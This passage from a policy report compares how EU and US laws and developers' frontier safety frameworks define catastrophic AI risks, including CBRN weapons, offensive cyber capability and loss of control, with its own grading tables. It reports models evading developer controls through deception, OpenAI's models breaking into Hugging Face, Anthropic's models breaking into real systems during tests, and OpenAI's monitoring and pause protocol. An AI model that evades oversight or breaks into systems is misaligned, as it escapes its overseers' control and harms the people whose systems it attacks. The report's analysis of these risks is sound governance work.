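The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that signs the chapter must assess four risks for each such model:

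- cyber offence, in the form of large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- CBRN attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

These four risks are a minimum, and signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. xAI (2026) describes this search as compiling a taxonomy of possible risks, analysing them, deciding which are systemic and writing scenarios for those. But xAI's published list contains only the Code's four.

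The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign in July, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

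The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but under its timetable the Commission could enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026. The compliance deadline for models on the market before August 2025 is August 2027.

### What California counts as catastrophic

SB 53 requires developers to manage "catastrophic risk", which it defines by both scale and conduct. In the text reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, the risk must be foreseeable and material. A frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also be doing at least one of three things:

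- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves out a common form of cyber misuse. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in hospital networks, directs every step of the attack and causes $2 billion in damage. The damage is large enough to meet the definition, but the incident falls outside it because people supervised the model throughout. The EU's cyber offence category would cover the incident, because it includes making attacks easier for malicious people. A developer that followed only the wording of SB 53 could assess the attacks a model carries out alone and ignore those it helps people carry out.

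The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot exclude a risk because a rival's chatbot already provides similar information. Anthropic chose a similar baseline in 2023. The law does not count falls in share prices as property damage.

SB 53 treats deception by a model as an incident to report, not as a catastrophic risk of its own. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services if a model uses deceptive techniques to get around their controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This duty applies even if nobody is hurt, whereas they must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

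SB 53 applies to fewer models than the EU rules. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes any later fine-tuning. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates has more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework. The others must publish a shorter transparency report on each new model.

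A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, responds to assessment results and uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from models in internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. That duty may explain why OpenAI's governance framework covers internal models only for risks of this kind. The legislature set no thresholds itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from shortly before it passed, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. The law therefore affects which risks developers list more than how well they cover them.

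To meet objections, SB 53's sponsors dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine who has to comply. The review doesn't cover the list of risks, so the legislature would have to add any new risk separately.

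### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered CBRN weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, but not a model that evades control. Later amendments brought the act close to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the two laws' definitions of a large developer, a frontier model and catastrophic risk as broadly the same.

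No federal law lists these risks yet. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it with Democratic support on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

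The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, keeps most of California's definition but adds cyber weapons to the CBRN item. A model that helped people develop a cyber weapon would fall under the definition even if they supervised it closely, which closes much of the gap in SB 53. The bill also replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available", so a developer could not exclude a risk merely because the model's advice fell short of an expert's.

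The bill would make any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, even if it hurt no one. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would probably count as a loss of control under the bill, but under SB 53 it would count only if someone had been killed or injured. In response to the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, wanted to go further and add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

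The House bill would also require frameworks from a different set of companies. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. That definition would include a heavily funded start-up that earns too little for SB 53's framework requirement to apply.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published separate principles for a federal law (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

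These texts differ more in the risks they list than in the procedures they set out. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same four measures in many US state bills and international rules: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

| Risk | EU Code | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Attacks and accidents | Expert-level help with a weapon | Help with a weapon that is not publicly available |
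| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale attacks | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | The same attacks, plus help with cyber weapons |
| Loss of control | Included | Evading the control of the developer or user | Same as SB 53 |
| Harmful manipulation | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Automated AI research | Only as a possible source of loss of control | Absent | Absent |

### Three developers' lists, before and after

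The lists of xAI, OpenAI and Meta all moved closer to the legal texts in the first half of 2026.

| Developer | Earlier list | Later list |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 30 December 2025: malicious use; loss of control | 30 June 2026: CBRN; offensive cyber; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026: cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
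| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025: cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 7 April 2026: the same risks plus loss of control |

xAI went from two categories to four but added only one new risk. Its December framework, dated two days before SB 53 took effect, quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk in full. In that document, xAI (2025) discussed CBRN weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use. The June framework made them separate domains and added harmful manipulation, with footnotes crediting the EU Code.

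The longer list came with less detail in some places. xAI's June framework describes how the company addresses CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but has no equivalent section on manipulation. To be released under the December framework, a model also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. Neither limit appears in the June framework's sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and reducing it. Someone who only counted domains would conclude that xAI's coverage had improved, although the company had removed two of the commitments that were easiest to check.

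OpenAI's newer list adds to the older one without replacing it. The governance framework serves as both OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. It also restores manipulation, but only as an exploratory domain. OpenAI had stopped treating manipulation as a critical risk thirteen months earlier, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

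OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the two legal texts. It begins with the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a phrase from the Code that xAI also uses. It then adds evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it. Both additions closely follow SB 53. OpenAI therefore lists unsupervised crimes under loss of control, whereas SB 53 groups them with cyberattacks.

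OpenAI's example of severe harm counts deaths and property losses, while SB 53's measure of scale also counts serious injuries. An incident that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's measure but not OpenAI's example. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI presents the example as only one kind of severe harm.

Meta added loss of control, which appears in both legal texts, but not manipulation, which appears only in the Code it refused to sign. This is what one would expect if the law had influenced Meta's list, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. Meta's main list also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which SB 53 includes.

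### Automated AI research and Anthropic's proposal

None of the three texts in the first table gives automated AI research a domain of its own. The Code and OpenAI's governance framework both mention self-improvement as one way people might lose control of a model. But AI systems could speed up research dramatically while still following instructions. Suppose a company's agents did a year's work on new models in a month, and its staff could stop them at any time. Nobody would have lost control, but the company might soon have models far more dangerous than its own safeguards, or anyone else's, could handle.

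The definition in SB 53 fits this concern poorly because it is built around a single harmful incident. Faster research makes other risks arrive sooner but does not itself kill anyone or destroy property. Lawmakers would have to act before any harm occurred, by requiring tests for a model's ability to speed up research.

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes a law that would name four "Enumerated Risks": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Developers would have to test their models for each risk, explain in a published framework how they evaluate it, and report on the remaining risk at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then give its own assessment. The proposal defines catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, but the duties apply to the four named risks, so a developer could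 not leave out automated research on the grounds that it had not yet caused an incident.

Anthropic describes the fourth risk as automated research and development "in key domains" that could accelerate or amplify the other three. This covers more than AI research and could include biology. Quartz (2026) described the risk more narrowly, as AI-accelerated AI development. A law would need to specify which domains count, because tests of whether a model can improve AI systems would reveal little about its ability to run a biology project.

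Anthropic's proposed list also omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which existing law covers. The company says it chose risks whose harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and expects the list to change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's own voluntary policy, by contrast, covers chemical weapons but not cyberattacks, which are on the proposed list.

The proposal would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's.

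A federal law could also make it harder for states to add risks later. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that Congress should build on the consensus in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This would give companies one set of rules, but a risk missing from the state laws could easily be left out of the federal law too. The draft Great American AI Act proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn a floor into a ceiling (Roll Call, 2026). Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws in place unless a federal law is at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's proposal. The FRONTIER Act would be hard to reconcile with that condition, because the independent assessments it requires concern catastrophic risk, which it defines without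 mentioning automated research.

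## Comparing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear coverage

More frameworks cover help with weapons of mass destruction than any other risk, and their thresholds for it are similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reviewed six member companies' frameworks and found that each company asks, with slight variations, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other resources. Two developers can still reach opposite conclusions from the same test result, because they consider different weapons or users, or use different baselines.

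### Which weapons have a threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set them only for chemical and biological weapons, though OpenAI and Meta list nuclear and radiological weapons for further research. G42 and Magic cover only biological weapons in the passages METR quoted in December 2025. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) and xAI's framework name all four kinds of weapon but set no threshold for any of them.

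A single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons may not be useful for all four. Amazon's threshold is whether a model would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Advice can help someone a great deal in making a biological weapon, but it cannot supply the fissile material for a nuclear one. A model could therefore far exceed a worrying level of biological capability without making a nuclear weapon any more likely. Google measures uplift in "reference scenarios" that it doesn't publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them involves a nuclear weapon.

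Developers also give chemical weapons less attention than biological ones. OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, because biological weapons could do more harm. A model strong in chemistry but weak in biology might stay below those indicators. Meta, by contrast, expanded its chemical coverage in 2026, when it added chemical weapons to an outcome for expert users that its 2025 framework had limited to biological ones.

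### Whose uplift counts

| Developer | People with little training or few resources | Experts and well-resourced teams |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Novel weapons: the model replaces a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model can make a biological threat without human intervention |
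| Google | Critical level: added expected harm on a severe scale; tracked level: a material risk of significant but not severe harm | No threshold |
| Meta | Outcome 1: known medium-impact weapons | Outcome 2: high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones; Outcome 3: novel high-impact biological weapons |
| Microsoft | High: a medium-skilled person and a known threat; Critical: a low-skilled person and a known threat | High: a novel threat; Critical: a highly dangerous novel threat |
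| Amazon | A non-expert can reliably produce and deploy a weapon | No threshold |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience can develop a biological weapon | Design of much more damaging novel biological weapons |
| Magic | A non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent | An expert can make a novel biological threat |

Companies use different labels for people with similar technical skills. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Microsoft calls a person with that education "medium-skilled" and reserves its Critical level for help to people with less education. A model that meaningfully helped science graduates make a known weapon would therefore reach High at both OpenAI and Microsoft, even though only OpenAI would call the graduates novices.

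Anthropic describes in unusual detail both the team that might develop a novel weapon and the harm the weapon could cause. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would replace expertise that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world have, and the weapon's consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. If a model reaches this level, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to a wider set of uses and to share policy recommendations with governments. OpenAI makes a stronger promise for its Critical level, saying it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

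Most of these thresholds would miss a model that is of little use to novices but lets a well-funded team of biologists make a known, highly dangerous agent much faster. Meta's Outcome 2 covers that case. Anthropic and OpenAI count help to experts mainly when the weapon is new. Microsoft rates "some assistance" to an expert with a known threat as Medium, and it may release a model at that level under its ordinary rules. Google sorts people by resources, not skill, so it would count help to a poorly funded expert but not to this team.

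The type of user a threshold is concerned with also affects how well a developer protects the model's weights. Google recommends moderate security for a model at its critical level, reasoning that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled at stealing it. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns well-resourced teams. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends much stronger security across the industry, but it does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

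### Uplift compared with what

Developers measure uplift against different baselines:

- OpenAI compares the model with tools available in 2021.
- Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold assumes access to the best AI models of 2023. Its threshold for non-novel weapons states no baseline.
- Google assumes a world without generative AI.
- Meta assumes a world without general-purpose AI when it decides which outcomes to list.
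- Microsoft uses currently available tools and information, including open-weights models, which anyone can download.
- Amazon uses other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compare each new model with a more or less fixed baseline. Microsoft's baseline rises whenever someone releases a better open model, and Amazon's wording allows its baseline to rise in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost". A rising baseline allows risk to increase gradually, as does comparing a new model with its rivals.

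The Forum also says fixed baselines may become too inflexible as the wider risk changes. Every competent model will eventually exceed a baseline of what people could do with the tools of 2021, even if it offers an attacker nothing they couldn't download elsewhere. Strict safeguards on such a model would achieve little.

That objection concerns how a developer should respond to a dangerous model, not how dangerous the model is, so a fixed baseline is the better choice for the threshold itself. Google uses the baseline without generative AI to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but considers rival models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If others have released similar models with few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk, so competitors can still lower the standard at this later stage.

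### An invented trial

Suppose a developer runs an uplift study with 150 science graduates who have no laboratory training. It gives them a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to one step in making a known biological weapon, and randomly assigns them to three groups.

| Resources allowed | Completed the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| Best open-weights model available today | 16 of 50 | 32% |
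| The new model | 20 of 50 | 40% |

The new model raises the success rate by 30 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 14 to 46 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gain over the open-weights model is only 8 points, with an interval of about −11 to +27, so the new model may add nothing.

For OpenAI, the 30-point gain would be evidence that the model had reached High. The trial is also relevant to Anthropic's non-novel threshold, Meta's Outcome 1 and both of Google's levels. Microsoft would count the graduates as medium-skilled, so its High level applies, but an uncertain gain of 8 points over an open-weights model is weak evidence of "meaningful uplift". Amazon might reach the same view, and could add that people who fail 30 times in 50 are not performing reliably. The trial provides no evidence about OpenAI's Critical level,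 Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold or Meta's other outcomes. Testing those would require trials with experts, who are scarce and expensive.

Even for the thresholds the trial is relevant to, the developer has to judge whether 30 points is enough. All the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed use a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that this makes companies hard to compare.

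The developer must also judge how closely the harmless task resembles the real one, and whether an attacker could complete the remaining steps. Information may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or materials. If the remaining steps together succeed one time in ten, the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 1 to 4 per cent. A company could reasonably describe this fourfold increase as either alarming or small. Google must also estimate how many people would try and how many they would hurt, because its critical level depends on expected harm. The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, since a single evaluation is seldom conclusive.

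### Two frameworks without a threshold

xAI and NVIDIA publish no threshold against which to judge the same trial. xAI trains its models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent, applies heightened safeguards when a user seems to be seeking weapons of mass destruction, and runs filters on questions about CBRN topics. It may also use benchmarks to measure what a model knows and how well it resists misuse. One advantage of these safeguards is that they apply before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. But xAI mentions "risk tiers" without publishing any for CBRN, so outsiders cannot tell what result would oblige it to strengthen the safeguards or delay a release.

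Simkin and colleagues give every hazard a score of up to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to observe. The formula suits ordinary product faults better than weapons. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins, so the number of deaths doesn't affect the score. A very unlikely hazard cannot score above 16, even if it would kill millions. NVIDIA's sample analysis gives disinformation a 49. The formula matters less for now because NVIDIA says it is not developing frontier models. It would place any such model in its highest risk category, which requires approval from an independent committee.

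### Why nearly every framework lists these weapons

Threat scenarios for biological weapons are easy to write, and because the attacker is human, nobody has to settle whether AI systems could have goals of their own. xAI calls exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative", but it expresses no similar doubt about people using models to build weapons.

Tests for biological risk also already exist. METR lists assessments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the research organisation RAND. For example, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Some results were worrying enough to justify a threshold. OpenAI reported that, before safeguards, the models behind its deep research tool were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

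Governments wanted frameworks to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks too. The UK government used biological and chemical weapons as its example at the Seoul summit, and the EU Code and California's SB 53 both name all four types. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. Meta notes that assessing some catastrophic risks will necessarily involve officials with the relevant expertise.

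These reasons are strongest for biological weapons and weaker for nuclear ones, which may explain why coverage is uneven within the domain. It is just as clear who the attacker would be in the nuclear case, and governments care at least as much about it, but OpenAI points out that companies cannot fully study nuclear risks without classified information.

### Grades

The table grades coverage on the 0 to 4 scale as of December 2026. The entries for G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere are based on METR's December 2025 survey.

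| Developer | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 | At least 1 | At least 1 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026; Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025, for radiological and nuclear |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026, for radiological and nuclear |
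| Google | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 |
| Amazon | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Frontier Model Safety Framework, listed by METR in December 2025 |
| xAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, August 2025 |
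| G42 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Magic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Naver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | AI Safety Framework |
| Cohere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |

Microsoft and Amazon score higher than Anthropic and OpenAI on nuclear and radiological weapons, so second-tier developers don't always have narrower coverage. The difference is partly due to how the frameworks are written. Microsoft and Amazon each set one threshold for all four types of weapon, whereas OpenAI explained why it could not yet set one for nuclear weapons.

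Meta's 4s are better supported than most because it gives figures for its response. For example, a model above the moderate risk level would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons development. The requirement falls to 40 per cent under a typical range of adversarial attacks. This standard is low, but outsiders can check whether a model meets it.

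xAI's grade was the hardest to settle. It describes tests and safeguards, which is more than a 1 requires, but it has no threshold and so cannot earn a 3. Its December 2025 framework would have scored higher for biological and chemical weapons, because it limited how many restricted questions a model could answer before release. Magic does describe a threshold, but METR quotes the company calling its capability levels "illustrative" and promising to develop the tests later, so it gets a 2.

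## Comparing thresholds for offensive cyber capability

Developers agree less about which cyber capabilities are dangerous than about which biological ones are. Most would worry about a model that helps a science graduate make a known biological weapon. For cyberattacks, OpenAI looks at what a model can do by itself, Google estimates how much harm it would add, Meta compares it with the time and money attackers now need, and Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

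### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning systems with fairly good protection, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could use in practice. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

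- It finds zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and turns them into working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help.
- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers. Tier 3 repeats the older framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. Tier 2 resembles High, but adds the condition that the model must give substantial help to "small organizations". Tier 1 is the lowest, but it still covers models that can give material technical help to an attack in progress, as long as the attack uses known methods.

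Google has a single level for cyber capability. A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Unlike Google's rules for CBRN weapons, its cyber rules have no lower level for harm that is significant but not severe.

Meta lists three outcomes:

- **Cyber 1:** a model makes it much cheaper or faster to break into an organisation with typical security for its kind, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
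- **Cyber 2:** a model automatically finds and exploits critical zero-days in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more, on average, to find.
- **Cyber 3:** a model greatly expands fraud, extortion and scams, which few other developers treat as catastrophic.

Amazon asks whether a model would help a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Microsoft tracks whether a model would help people attempt highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. G42 sets a cyber threshold as well as a biological one. Magic describes all its thresholds, including the cyber one, as illustrative. NVIDIA names cyber offence as a hazard but sets no threshold for it.

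xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) calls malicious cyber offence a core risk. xAI promises benchmarks for what its models can do, whether they refuse harmful requests and whether they detect malicious intent, but it doesn't publish a level that would call for a stronger response. It also acknowledges that frontier models can already give "meaningful uplift" in planning attacks and developing the tools for them. Other developers wrote their thresholds to detect much the same thing, so the missing level matters more here than it would for a distant risk.

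| Threshold | Who gets help | Target | What the model does alone | What the developer measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Anyone | Reasonably hardened systems, or any useful flaw | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | Capability |
| OpenAI Tier 2 | Small organisations | Same as High | Same as High | Capability |
| OpenAI Critical and Tier 3 | Anyone | Hardened systems | Everything after receiving a goal | Capability |
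| Google uplift level 1 | Anyone | Not specified | Not specified | Expected harm |
| Meta Cyber 1 | Anyone | Organisations with typical security | Not specified | Time or money saved, and resulting loss |
| Meta Cyber 2 | Anyone | Popular software | Finding and exploiting flaws | Expert time replaced, and resulting loss |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled attackers | Software with valuable unknown flaws | Developing and using attacks | Capability beyond public tools |

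### The missing row in Anthropic's policy

Among the leading developers, only Anthropic lacks a cyber threshold in its voluntary policy (version 3.4, July 2026).

Anthropic had not set a cyber threshold before the 2026 rewrite either. In version 2.2, from May 2025, it listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed more investigation, and promised to consult experts and test models before or after release. That text would have earned a coverage grade of 2, the grade for an exploratory domain. Anthropic removed it in the rewrite, and Williams and Freund found no explanation.

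*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have broken into real systems during tests, so weak models can't be the reason Anthropic has no cyber threshold of its own. A more likely reason is that its voluntary policy now addresses global catastrophes, and an attack that shut down a country's hospitals for a week might fall short of that scale. But Anthropic has not given this reason, and its legislative proposal counts offensive cyber operations among the four risks that developers should have to test for. A company that holds that view would be expected to have a cyber threshold in its own policy.

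The Frontier Compliance Framework partly fills the gap, since Anthropic describes it as covering cyber offence and SB 53 requires the company to follow it. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks directed by people, so the law would not stop Anthropic from narrowing the framework's coverage of them.

### What the thresholds measure

In biology, developers pay close attention to the user's training, because someone has to do the laboratory work. Software can carry out an entire cyberattack, and a model that needs no guidance is equally useful to an expert and a beginner. This may be why most cyber thresholds describe what the model does alone and leave out the user. Amazon's reference to moderately skilled attackers and OpenAI's Tier 2 are exceptions. Because of Tier 2's wording, a model that greatly helped a large intelligence agency but was too expensive for small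 groups to run could reach High in one OpenAI document without clearly reaching Tier 2 in the other.

The thresholds also depend on the target's defences. A model might be unable to break into a bank but able to cheaply attack thousands of dental practices that run old software. Meta's Cyber 1 would cover this if the total loss were large enough, because Meta compares the target with others of its kind. The model would fall short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires hardened targets. It might still reach High, because OpenAI gives attacks on reasonably hardened systems as an example of removing bottlenecks, not as a requirement.

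Thresholds that depend on autonomy can miss models that greatly help human attackers. A model that makes a skilled criminal ten times as productive, but stops for instructions every few minutes, might not count as automation. Google's level would cover such a model if the added harm were severe. xAI also focuses on attacks that models carry out "in concert with human actors", although it has no level for them.

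Developers disagree most over whether to measure capability or harm. A capability threshold is easier to test because a model either breaks into a test system or doesn't. But harm also depends on how many people would attack and how quickly defenders would respond. Google's approach takes both into account, though outsiders can't check the resulting estimate, and two careful analysts could disagree about it by a factor of ten.

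### One flaw and five weeks of expert work

Suppose a developer gives a model the source code of a popular file-sharing program. Without further help, the model finds a previously unknown flaw and builds a working attack on the latest version. A team of experts would have needed five weeks to do the same.

Finding and exploiting a useful flaw in one program is probably enough for OpenAI's High level if the model can do it repeatedly, because it has then automated both steps. It isn't enough for Critical, which requires working attacks on many hardened critical systems.

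Whether the model meets Meta's Cyber 2 threshold depends on how the experts would have spent the five weeks, because the threshold counts only the time needed to find a flaw. If they would have spent three weeks finding it and two weeks building the attack, the search time would fall short of the required month, but four and a half weeks of searching would satisfy that part of the threshold. Meta also uses an average, so it would need results from more than one flaw, and the attacks would have to be capable of causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

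Google would have to estimate the harm. Suppose 20 criminal groups would use the model, each would become 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, and a successful attack would cost its victims $300 million. The added expected harm would be 20 × 0.05 × $300 million, or $300 million. If the program's maker issued a fix in time to stop half the attacks, the figure would fall to $150 million. Google doesn't publish the amount that counts as severe, so outsiders can't tell whether either figure would reach its threshold.

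| Developer | Has the model reached the threshold? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Probably | Whether it can repeat the result |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | It would need to attack many hardened critical systems |
| Google | Unclear | The number of attackers, the damage and the speed of repair |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Unclear | The time experts need to find such flaws, and the possible loss |
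| Amazon | Probably | Whether public tools can already do the same |
| xAI | No published threshold | xAI's own judgement |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |

If the model in the example needed an expert to point it towards the right part of the code, the case for placing it at OpenAI's High level and Meta's Cyber 2 would be weaker, because both depend on automation. Google's estimate might hardly change, since criminal groups can hire experts.

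### Astra and the Critical threshold

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, a practice contest in breaking into computer systems, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 per cent in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity.

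On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert judgement. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and arranged for government agencies to test the model.

Eleven days later OpenAI also disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

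OpenAI's two-week training pause was less closely tied to its Preparedness Framework than Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests. The article says the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and describes the pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns. In OpenAI's later account, the pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. Some training and testing of Astra also continued, provided that it met the new requirements.

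This was still compatible with the framework, because OpenAI had promised to halt development only until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself decides what that standard is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, objected that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still defining stricter requirements after it suspected that Astra had reached the threshold, which supports the objection. But the rule did have an effect, as OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and did not restart the large training run until 28 August.

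#### The evidence that Astra was Critical

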